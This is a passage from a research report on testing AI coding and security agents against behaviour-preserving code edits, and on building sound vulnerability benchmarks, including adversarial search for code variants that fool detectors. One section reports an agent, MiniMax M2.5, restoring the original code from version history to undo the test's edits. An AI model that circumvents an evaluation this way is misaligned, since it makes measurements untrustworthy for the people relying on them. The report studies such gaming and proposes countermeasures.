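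The choice of tasks could also inflate the drop. The researchers used only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had found within 20 minutes. A program can be written in many equivalent ways, some of which suit an agent better than others. Keeping only programs whose flaws an agent has found favours those whose original form happened to suit it, so a rewritten version will tend to be harder even if the edits aren't harmful in themselves.

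Zhu and colleagues addressed this objection in the follow-up by drawing eight tasks at random from the 186, whether or not an agent had solved them. Success rates fell from 66.7% to 36.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 20.8% to 9.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 8.3% to 2.6% for Claude Opus 5. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although eight tasks are few and Claude Opus 5's 8.3% is only two successes in 24 attempts.

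### Chance, and changes in behaviour

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same code. If it solves a task in 63% of attempts, two attempts will have different outcomes about 47% of the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37). The flips between neighbouring versions could therefore be largely chance, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeat runs that would rule this out. Starting from versions the agent had solved makes later failures even more likely. The Mongoose example shows how reorganised code might mislead an agent, but not that the reorganisation caused the failure.

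The main experiment is less affected by variation between runs. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to nine times per task, its average performance gap between original and edited code varied by only 2 points.

It is less certain that the edits preserved behaviour. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that tests and fuzzing can miss differences. They checked 63 edited programs by hand and judged 58 equivalent to the originals. The other five handled missing values differently. In one, a missing name now selected a default instead of causing a crash. The researchers accept these changes because their test inputs are never empty, but strictly speaking the programs' semantics changed.

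Replaying a known input shows that one way of triggering the flaw still works. An added safeguard could have blocked other ways, which would make the task harder for any reader. This can't explain the whole drop, because edits that reorganise code lowered success by 14.1 points on average, about as much as edits that add safeguards (13.8 points).

### Words or structure?

Renaming tests measure lexical sensitivity, which is how much an agent's success depends on names and comments. Most of the edits in the Chicago study mainly test structural sensitivity, which is how much success depends on how developers divide and arrange the code. The two kinds of sensitivity have different causes. An agent that trusts a misleading name has relied on a shortcut, while one that loses track of a value as it passes through several files may read every line correctly but fail to work out how the lines fit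 together.

Agents are still sensitive to the names used in code. Renaming alone lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 63.3% to 30.0%. A language model had chosen the new names to fit the surrounding code. Neutral names produced by a fixed rule did less harm, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the language model's names were more misleading because they fit the code.

But agents can undo much of this damage. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol first spent up to $8 rewriting the edited code to make flaws easier to find. When told which edit had been applied, it regained an average of 25.9 points on standard edits but only 3.5 on those modelled on ordinary development. An agent can replace bad names with sensible ones fairly easily, but it is much harder to recover an earlier arrangement of the code or find one that works as well.

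Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, found that wording had little effect on the newer models when they could see all the relevant code. They changed the names or layout of 164 small functions, or added code that never runs, and had models translate the original and altered versions into Python. GPT-4.1, from 2025, succeeded on 92.9% of the originals and 90.0% of the altered versions, while Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 88.3% to 90.5%. The older Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 2024, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. The functions come from a well-known public benchmark, so the models may have memorized some of them, and translating a function is easier than finding a flaw in an entire project.

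Cleaning up the code first did not always help in that study. For GPT-4.1, it corrected 69.8% of the translations that the changes had broken, but it broke 8.4% of those that had still been correct. Li, Li and colleagues found in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) that changing code can even help a detector by removing misleading cues.

The Chicago study can't completely separate the effect of wording from that of structure, because reorganising code usually creates new functions that need names, and one of the 21 kinds of edit involves renaming. An experiment that held the wording constant as far as possible would give a clearer answer.

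Another possible explanation is that the models did better on the original code because they saw these public projects, and perhaps the reports of their flaws, during training. Zhu and colleagues applied four of the edits in reverse to the original code, and this too tended to lower success. If one arrangement were harder to follow, reversing the edit should have helped. The researchers argue against this explanation because models have probably seen the neighbouring versions as well, but they did not repeat the runs for those comparisons. Flaws discovered after a model's training ended would provide a cleaner test.

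Even a purely structural effect wouldn't show that agents fail to understand programs. People also find it harder to follow a calculation across several files than within one function, and the study included no human reviewers for comparison.

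## How should a test of robustness to surface changes be built?

A robustness test compares an agent's success on original code with its success on rewritten code that behaves the same. The Chicago study made this comparison, but chance, the choice of tasks and small changes in behaviour made its results harder to interpret. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) shows how better design can reduce these problems. Its agents repaired ordinary bugs rather than looking for vulnerabilities, but a security test needs the same steps.

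### Choosing the changes

Mahmud and colleagues edit Python code in 14 ways. Some edits resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition. Others add code that has no effect. Two of these insert words from the task description, to test whether an agent that searches for those words goes to the wrong part of the code.

A robustness test must specify how many edits are made and where, as well as which ones. An agent may cope when 5% of the lines change and fail when half of them do, so a claim that it is "robust to refactoring" means little without those details. The researchers wrote a small programming language, VDL (Variant Distribution Language), to specify them exactly. A VDL program takes a codebase and makes random choices about how to edit it. Each run produces a different variant, and the program defines how likely each variant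 is.

The VDL program in the experiment creates a variant as follows:

1. It picks three of the 14 kinds of edit at random.
2. For each kind, it selects every file that the correct repair would change, plus a random share of the other source files.
3. In each selected file, it makes the edit at 70% of the places where the edit is possible.

The program never changes the test files and does not use the agent's results on earlier variants. In a typical variant, it targeted about 7% of the source lines.

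Combining three kinds of edit covers a wide range of changes but makes it hard to tell which kind caused a failure. For this reason, *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after a review, applies only one kind per variant. Mahmud and colleagues describe VDL programs that would make a single kind of edit, make only ordinary refactorings, or edit only files that the repair doesn't touch, but they have not run them.

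Renaming needs care because the task description may mention the original name. If an agent is asked to fix `parse_date` but the function now has another name, the task is harder even though the program behaves the same. The test should either update the description or leave such names unchanged. Mahmud and colleagues rename only local variables that other code is unlikely to depend on, so their results are weak evidence about function names, which had the most influence in Face/Off.

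### Checking that behaviour stays the same

Edits meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen took 39 such edits from four earlier publications and applied them to C and C++ functions (*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, 2025). They checked up to 20 results per edit by hand and found that 23 of the 39 edits had changed the behaviour of at least one function. One edit moved a variable's definition into the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed there. The original publications had used other data, and some edits failed on cases their designers hadn't considered.

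Even consistent renaming can break a program that uses reflection, which means that it inspects its own structure while running. This Python function is an example:

```python
def receipt(price):
    tax = price * 0.2
    return "Tax: {tax}".format(**locals())
```

`locals()` collects the function's variables by name, and `format` uses those names to fill in the text. If a tool renames the variable `tax` to `levy`, the text still refers to `tax` and the function crashes.

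Reordering can also change behaviour. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for whole numbers, but Python also uses `+` to join text, so swapping could turn "ab" into "ba". The order may also matter where programmers have redefined `+` for their own types (operator overloading). Mahmud and colleagues therefore swap the two sides only when a separate tool can determine that both have a safe type.

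An edit can also introduce a name that refers to the wrong definition. For example, one edit rewrites a loop to use Python's built-in function `next`. If the project has its own function called `next`, the new code could call that one instead. The tool looks for such clashes and skips those places.

These cases are rare, but a single variant can contain thousands of edits. If one edit in 10,000 is unsafe and each variant contains 2,000 edits, about 18% of variants will behave differently from the original.

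The researchers looked for remaining errors with differential testing, which runs the same tests on two versions of a program and compares the results. They applied each kind of edit wherever possible in three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant before giving it to an agent.

Differential testing can prove that two versions differ, but not that they are equivalent, because it covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise. This is a serious limitation for security. For example, a test of the array function might check only that all ten scores are zero after a reset, which is true of both the flawed loop and the repaired one. If an edit accidentally turned `<=` into `<`, the test would still pass even though the flaw was gone, and an agent that correctly reported no flaw would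 be marked wrong.

A security test should therefore also confirm that a known input still triggers the flaw, as the Chicago study did. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests an agent that looks for flaws in AI-agent software, similarly requires each altered project to start, pass a basic test and respond to a known attack as before. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), two of the researchers marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept them unchanged while editing the code around them. They used artificial examples because automated edits to real vulnerabilities can easily alter the flaw.

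### Degradation as a difference between expected success rates

Because an agent's results vary between attempts, the test has to compare probabilities. Let *p*(*C*) be the probability that an agent completes a task in one run when the codebase is *C*. Let *C*₀ be the original codebase, and *D* the distribution of variants that the VDL program defines. The degradation on that task is:

degradation = *p*(*C*₀) − E[*p*(*C*)], with *C* drawn from *D*

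E stands for the expected value, the average over all variants weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on the original, and 90%, 70% and 50% of the time on three equally likely variants. Its average on the variants is 70%, so the degradation is 10 percentage points.

Mahmud and colleagues estimate this by running the agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 new variants. One run per variant may seem too few, but it gives the most precise estimate of the average for a fixed number of runs. With *R* runs in total and *K* runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate on variants is:

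(*K*σ² + ν) ÷ *R*

Here σ² measures how much the success probability differs between variants, and ν measures the average randomness of runs on the same variant. Increasing *K* raises the variance, because the test then samples fewer variants.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the variants and 50% of the time on the other half. Running 20 variants once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 10 points, while running four variants five times each gives about 14 points. But single runs can't show which variants are difficult. To claim that a particular edit caused a failure, researchers have to run that variant and the original many times.

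### How many runs are enough?

With 20 runs on the original and 20 on the variants, a test can detect only very large changes on a single task. If the true success rate is 80% on both, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.126, or 12.6 points

The 95% margin is about twice this, or 25 points. If an agent succeeded in 17 runs on the original and 14 on the variants, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 490 runs on each side.

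Averaging over 26 tasks like this one reduces the margin for the mean to about 5 points. The margin would be even smaller if the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on many of those tasks, because such results vary less.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs when nothing is changed. They ran each of 12 agent setups ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in open-source projects. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gap remained when they set the models' temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero. On one task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then diverged over a minor choice of words, and only one succeeded.

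With the variation typical of that study, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine full runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Researchers who run each original and each variant only once may therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the edits.

A test may also miss a real effect. In *AgentXploit*, renaming, removing comments and moving files lowered success from 71.7% to 68.3% on 20 tasks with three runs each. The agent succeeded on both versions in 39 of the 60 pairs of runs and failed on both in 15. It succeeded only on the original in four pairs and only on the altered version in two. *AgentXploit* treats this as evidence that the agent depends little on names, comments and file locations. But four against two could easily be chance, and a simple 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a gain of about 5 percentage points to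 a loss of about 11.

Averages can also hide how consistent an agent is. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A team that plans to run a security tool once on each code change should care more about the average and the share solved every time than about the share solved at least once.

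### What the repository study found

Mahmud and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and three open models from 2026: Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. They ran each model in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and OpenCode, which has many more tools. Of the 54 tasks, 28 came from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They ran each task 40 times with each of the eight combinations of model and harness, for a total of 17,280 runs.

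Counting the two benchmarks separately gives 16 configurations. The agents did worse on the variants in 13 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points. If the edits had no effect, 16 tests at the 95% level would produce about one significant result on average, so the edits probably do some harm. But the researchers caution that their confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow. A stricter method that is valid for any sample size gives a margin of 7 to 8 points, which would leave none of the drops significant.

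The models' ranking by robustness changed with the harness and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the most. Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, harness and tasks. A buyer should therefore test the combination they plan to use. Some of the reordering could be due to chance, because differences of a few points are close to the margin of error.

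The same applies to their finding that the simpler harness was more robust. On SWE-bench Pro, agents lost an average of 1.9 points in mini-SWE-agent and 3.7 in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Verified, they lost 1.25 and 1.65, and Qwen alone accounts for most of OpenCode's loss.

Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop, the largest in the study, and the others fell by roughly 2.5 points on average. One of those three tasks comes from Element Web, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript. The edits affect only Python files, so they are unlikely to have made that task much harder, and part of the drop may be chance. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration showed a significant change. A 5% error rate could produce about 22 false positives, so these results don't identify particular tasks as fragile.

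The researchers kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, which may have inflated its drops, as the choice of tasks may have done in the Chicago study. They ran the originals again 20 times, so a single lucky success doesn't inflate the baseline, but an original that really was easier for the model would still inflate it.

The edits also raised the cost of agents' successful runs on SWE-bench Verified in all eight configurations, by up to 23%. A test that reports only success rates would not show this increase.

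All these intervals describe the 54 chosen tasks and would be wider for repair tasks in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which applies to a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which applies to the wider population of similar questions. A company that wants to know how a tool will do on its own code needs to estimate generalized accuracy, which requires more tasks as well as more runs.

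### Families of equivalent puzzles

Instead of drawing new variants at random, researchers can build a fixed family from each task. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this with 16 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which an agent has to recover a secret text called the flag. Each family has 24 versions, including the original, and the researchers confirmed that the official solution still worked on them. They tested nine models from 2025, four of them at two reasoning levels, with five runs per version. These are some of the average success rates:

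| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---:|
| Original | 98.0 |
| Renamed | 97.3 |
| Added comments | 97.0 |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5 |
| Mixture of added loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0 |
| The same mixture, with renaming | 55.7 |

The family structure shows how edits interact. Renaming lowered performance by less than one point on its own but by about eight points when the code also contained the mixture of additions. A study that tested renaming only by itself would have missed the larger drop. The mixture also lowered performance much more than any one kind of addition, although Honarvar and colleagues limited its size to keep the programs about equally long. The new names were random or taken from general programming vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't test names that make a particular flaw look safe.

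The agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens in 97.9% of the failures and submitted wrong flags in only 1.1%. Agents made about twice as many tool calls on the mixture as on the originals, so the lower scores partly measure how much extra work the edits caused. A larger token budget might have reduced the drop.

Three of the challenges only required the agent to run a supplied program. Agents solved nearly every version of these, because doing so didn't require understanding the code. Such tasks make an agent look more robust than it is. If the edits can't affect three of 16 tasks, the average drop across all 16 is almost a fifth smaller than the average across the other 13.

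### Average-case, worst-case and adaptive tests

The VDL experiment measures average performance on randomly chosen variants. An attacker wouldn't choose at random. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on the original and on nine of ten equally likely variants, but never on the tenth. The average drop is only 8 points, but anyone who can choose the tenth variant causes a drop of 80. Different tests therefore support different claims:

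| Test | How researchers choose the variants | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | At random from a stated distribution | The expected drop for code from that distribution |
| Worst-case search | By looking for variants on which the model fails | That harmful variants exist and can cause at least this much loss |
| Adaptive | By searching with knowledge of the tool and its defences | How the tool held up against an attacker with that knowledge and budget |

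*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness, defined as 1 minus the highest risk that any permitted attack can cause, from stability under small changes. In practice, researchers can't try every permitted change, so a search can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) show in *Auto-SPT* how much the result depends on the range of edits. They tested clone detectors, models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. They searched for a rewritten program that still passed the original's unit tests but that the detector treated as different. They measured the distance the detector assigned to the two programs, from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated).

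The search reached an average distance of 0.24 for CodeBERT (2020) and 0.29 for EmbeddingGemma (2025) when it used four familiar kinds of edit from earlier work. With 20 new kinds devised by a language model, it reached 0.95 and 0.80. With 20 different ways of making the four familiar edits, it reached only 0.53 for CodeBERT, so the variety of edits mattered more than their number. A detector that passed the original test could have looked far more robust than it was. Both models are small, and large agents may respond differently.

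Hooda and colleagues also trained CodeBERT on altered programs. Training on one earlier set of edits helped most against that set and only slightly against the new kinds. A robustness test should therefore include kinds of edit the developer didn't use in training.

A claim that a defence resists attackers requires an adaptive test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that such a test should use the strongest possible attacker, who knows the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a check from earlier research that a search for problems should consistently do better with a larger budget. If it doesn't, the search may be weak, and its failure to find problems is poor evidence that the tool is safe.

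### Comparing with neutral edits of the same size

A drop in score after misleading edits doesn't prove that the misleading content caused it. GPT-5.2's score in Spiess and colleagues' study fell by a similar amount after almost any change, so someone testing only one kind of edit could easily have blamed the wrong cause.

*Compared to What?* (2026) deals with this problem in medical questions by pairing each targeted change to a patient's description with a neutral paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. If the model's answers change as often after the paraphrases as after the targeted changes, the targeted content may not matter. Exact matching isn't always possible. One large change required 222 token edits, but the closest paraphrase after 50 attempts had only 142.

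A suitable control for names in code changes the same identifiers in the same places but uses neutral names, much as Face/Off did with its placeholders. A control for inserted code adds the same amount of text on an unrelated subject. Mahmud and colleagues had no such control. Adding one would show whether words from the task description misled the agents or the extra code simply distracted them.

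### Changes that should alter the verdict

A test also needs edits that should change the answer, because a tool that flags everything will give the same answer after any harmless edit. For the array function, researchers can apply the same renaming to the flawed loop and the repaired loop. With either set of names, a good detector should report the flaw when the condition is `<=` and not when it is `<`.

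*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) builds a benchmark with edits that preserve a program's behaviour and edits that change it. It keeps an edit of the first kind only if the program still passes every test, and one of the second kind only if at least one test fails. A vulnerability benchmark needs a stricter rule, because an edit can break a program without removing its flaw. In the repaired version, the known attack should fail and the program's normal functions should still work.

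*SCRBench* (2026) creates behaviour-changing edits by replacing operators, a standard way to plant bugs when testing software, and notes that these edits cover common operator mistakes, not every kind of real bug. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) had models write tests for changed programs. The tests got worse even when a program's behaviour had not changed, though less than when it had. This suggests that the models reacted partly to the amount of changed text.

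Researchers should report individual changes in verdict as well as average accuracy. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) found that renaming in hardware code raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (2024) by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Average accuracy did not reveal these errors because even more answers changed from wrong to right. Repeated runs on the unchanged code would show how many such changes to expect by chance.

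### Agents that undo the edits

An agent can also defeat the test by restoring the original code. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, MiniMax M2.5 checked the project's version history, saw that the latest entry had introduced the odd-looking code, and restored the previous version. Agents did this so often in early trials that the researchers limited the number of files affected by edits containing task words. This made the edits less conspicuous, but also made the test milder.

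An agent that restores the original code will look more robust than it is. If the edits would lower success by 10 points but the agent restores the original in 20% of runs, the measured drop will be about 8 points. Researchers can prevent this by removing the original from the version history and giving the unedited codebase the same kind of history. They should also search the agent's commands for attempts to restore files and report how often these succeed.

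Cleaning up confusing code is different, because an agent could also do that in a real project. Claude Opus 4.5 simplified some of the added conditions while making a repair. This takes extra work and makes the final patch larger, which creates more chances for mistakes. The results should include these runs and count the extra work and any new errors.

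## How should a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities be built?

A robustness test starts from an existing set of flaws, so mistakes in that set carry over into its results. Some widely used benchmarks have so many wrong labels that a perfect detector would score badly, yet a simple word count scores well on them. Newer benchmarks avoid most labelling errors by requiring an input that crashes the program, but this limits them to flaws that cause crashes.

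### Where the labels come from

The makers of large collections usually label code automatically. They find commits (recorded changes to a codebase) in which developers fixed a security flaw, and they label the earlier version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. But developers often change other functions in the same commit. If they fix an overflow by adding a buffer-size parameter to a function, they also have to edit every function that calls it, and the callers then count as vulnerable too.

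Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, compared the accuracy of such labels, partly by checking samples of 50 functions themselves and partly from an earlier audit. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three collections:

| "Vulnerable" labels that were correct (%) | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
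|---|---:|---:|
| Devign | 24 | 47 |
| Big-Vul | 25 | 39 |
| CVEfixes | 52 | – |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 65 |
| SVEN, labelled by hand | 94 | – |

The figures for Devign differ by 23 points, probably in part because the reviewers followed different rules. Ding and colleagues, for example, did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread over several functions. Even under the same rules, the two experts in the second audit gave the same label to only 82% of functions before discussing them.

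If only 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul are actually vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag only those, giving it a measured recall of 39% and an F1 score of at most 56%. But the best published detector that Risse and colleagues found for Big-Vul had an F1 score of 96%. A detector could reach that score only by reproducing many of the wrong labels.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to reduce these errors. They merged four older collections and kept a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

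- It was the only function that a security commit changed.
- The flaw's description in the US National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file and the commit changed no other function there.

In samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The result was 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others.

These rules exclude many flaws whose repair involved several functions, so PrimeVul probably overrepresents flaws with small, local fixes. The "safe" functions are the repaired versions and the unchanged functions from the same commits, and some may contain undiscovered flaws.

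Labels for individual lines can also be misleading. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) marked the statements that an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul. The developers' patches changed only 37% of these statements. In 113 of the functions, the patches changed none of them, often because the developer had added a check above the dangerous line instead of changing the line itself. A benchmark that treats the changed lines as the right answer therefore rewards a tool for predicting where the repair will go.

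### Copies, dates and projects

Programmers copy code, so the same function can end up in both the training data and the test data, where a model can recognise it without analysing it. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes and 12.7% in Big-Vul were exact copies of training functions. DiverseVul had removed duplicates but missed copies that differed in spacing, so its figure was still 3.3%. PrimeVul strips out spaces and line breaks before comparing functions, but would still miss a copy with one renamed variable.

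A random split can also put a repaired function in the training data and its older, flawed version in the test data, so the model trains on code written after the code it is tested on. It can divide functions that one commit fixed in the same way between the training and test data. PrimeVul uses the oldest 80% of the data for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and it keeps each commit's functions together.

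Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul, where it had an F1 score of 68.3%. The same trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, lower than the roughly 5% it would have scored by flagging everything as vulnerable. Training on PrimeVul raised the model's score on that benchmark to 18.1%.

Some of that fall comes from the mix of code, because F1 drops when flaws are rarer. The researchers also measured the share of flaws a detector misses when its threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.5%, which doesn't depend on the mix. StarCoder2 missed 69% of the flaws in Big-Vul after training there, and 90% of those in PrimeVul after training on PrimeVul. So the mix doesn't explain the whole drop, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of better labels, fewer copies and the split by date.

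A split by date still lets the same project appear in both the training and test data, so a detector can benefit from a project's house style, as Imgrund and colleagues found with code formatting. Testing on projects that are absent from the training data prevents this. A few large projects can also dominate an average. Pinzger and colleagues took at most ten pairs from any project because TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim supply 43% of the 414 PrimeVul test pairs they could retrieve.

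### Can anyone judge a function by itself?

Risse and colleagues object to asking a model to judge single functions. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, and found that 88% did this. One function in DiverseVul divides a size by a parameter called `num_splits`. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but there is no flaw if every caller checks the value first, and the function's code is the same in both cases.

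After removing wrong labels, the researchers had 151 vulnerable functions. They concluded that none could be confirmed as vulnerable without information from outside the function, most often what another function does or which arguments a caller can pass. They also tried to invent a plausible setting in which each of 90 functions labelled safe would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

The array example used throughout this report fails the same test. The line that gives `scores` ten slots is outside `reset_scores`, so a reader who sees only the function can't tell whether `player <= 10` is a mistake.

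Single functions can still be useful evidence. A reviewer who sees an unchecked division can reasonably call it suspicious, and inventing a careless caller for a safe function is easy, so it proves little. The objection applies to benchmarks that demand a definite yes or no. A low score on such a benchmark may reflect missing information, and a very high one suggests that the detector is using something other than the flaw.

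To see what that might be, Risse and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on word counts alone, ignoring word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop, and the classifier's F1 score on Big-Vul was 86%. On Devign it scored 62%, against 68% for the best published detector, but both scores are close to the roughly 65% that flagging every function would achieve, because 47.9% of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable. On DiverseVul, word counts scored only 11%, far below the best model's 48%, so that collection seems harder to exploit this way. Word counts and the code-metrics classifier described earlier are quick checks to run on any new benchmark.

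Access to the whole codebase helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Pinzger and colleagues gave agents tools to search the project around each function. One agent proposed exploitable statements, and another traced the data reaching each one before confirming it or ruling it out. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system judged both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly in 42% of 200 pairs, compared with about 25% for random labels. The best result they cite from earlier methods is 33.8%.

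Across the four models tested, the agents also confirmed a flaw in 23% to 61% of patched functions. The researchers counted all of these as false alarms, though some may be real flaws other than the patched one. The agents could read the code but not run it.

### How a balanced test hides false alarms

In PrimeVul's test data, 695 of 25,911 functions, or 2.7%, are vulnerable. If *p* is the share of functions with a flaw, then:

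precision = recall × *p* ÷ (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Take a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and let it check 10,000 functions. At PrimeVul's rate, 270 are vulnerable and 9,730 are safe. The detector correctly reports 216 flaws and raises about 487 false alarms, so its precision is about 31%. The same detector looks very different on other mixes:

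| Share of functions with a flaw | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 86% |
| 2.7% | 216 | 487 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.27% | 22 | 499 | 4% | 8% |

A company that saw only the balanced test would expect one false alarm in 17 reports, but in code like PrimeVul's it would get more than two false alarms for every real flaw. The last row may be closer to ordinary software, because PrimeVul's functions all come from commits that fixed a flaw.

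At PrimeVul's proportion of vulnerable functions, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 2.2% for half of its reports to be right, and about 0.25% for 90% to be right. A balanced test with 500 safe functions could not measure the lower rate, because it would produce only one or two false alarms.

Conventional tools have the same difficulty. Pinzger and colleagues cite a comparison of five static analysers on 112 known memory bugs in C and C++. The best, CodeQL, detected 31, but only 0.24% of its reports matched a known bug. Some of the other reports may have pointed to real, unrecorded problems, but someone would have had to read them all to find out.

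### Benchmarks that require a working input

A test can avoid disputed labels by making the agent prove that a flaw exists. CyberGym, which supplied the tasks for the Chicago study, does this with flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. As Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, explain, they built each task in four steps:

1. They took a flaw for which OSS-Fuzz had stored an input that crashes the program.
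2. They searched the project's commits from the day before OSS-Fuzz recorded the fix, and found the first version that the input no longer crashed. This gave them the code just before and just after the patch.
3. They had GPT-4.1 turn the developer's note on the patch into a short description of the flaw, and dropped cases where the note was too vague or covered several fixes.
4. They ran the stored input on both versions again and removed near-duplicate tasks.

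The tasks come from 188 projects with a median of about 387,000 lines of code. In the standard setting, level 1, the agent receives the unpatched code and the description. It submits an input, sees what happens and can try again. It succeeds if the input triggers a sanitizer in the unpatched code but not in the patched version. A sanitizer is a tool that stops the program when it detects an error such as a stray write.

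CyberGym's level 0 withholds the description, while level 2 adds details of the crash and level 3 also adds the patch. GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 3.5% of tasks at level 0, so a CyberGym score means little unless the level is reported with it.

Most vulnerability reports are less structured than OSS-Fuzz data. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 38,201 public records and narrowed them to 898 with enough information to reproduce the flaw. One agent then compiled each old program, another produced a crashing input and a third isolated the fix. This worked for 200 flaws at an average cost of $0.87 each. Two of the researchers inspected the results by hand and removed, for example, ready-made patches in the bug reports that an agent could have copied.

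SEC-bench gives the agent the sanitizer's report as well as a description. The agent's input must trigger the right type of error at the expected place in the code. The best agents in 2025 succeeded on 18% of these tasks.

Running the code does not remove every grading error. During CyberGym's first evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed both the unpatched and patched programs, so none counted as a success. Some had exposed previously unknown flaws, and others showed that the official patch was incomplete. Wang and colleagues corrected 18 such cases of incomplete patches.

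Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *SEC-bench Pro* by running each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software. A language model then judges from the results whether the input triggered the intended flaw. When checked against the correct answers for the cases studied, the judge had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. A benchmark that relies on such a judge should repeat this check whenever it adds a new kind of software.

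### Scores near the ceiling

When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5, released later that year, solved 22.0% of a sample of 300 tasks. An online summary of Anthropic's results, *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. The security company depthfirst notes in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

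At that level the test can hardly separate the best models. Some of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks, such as a description that doesn't match the patch, so depthfirst argues that a gain from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which added to confusion about how far apart the two were, although Mythos was much better at developing exploits.

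Two successors from 2026 are harder. SEC-bench Pro has 344 tasks based on flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness solved 58% of them, while the open model GLM-5 solved 13, or about 4%.

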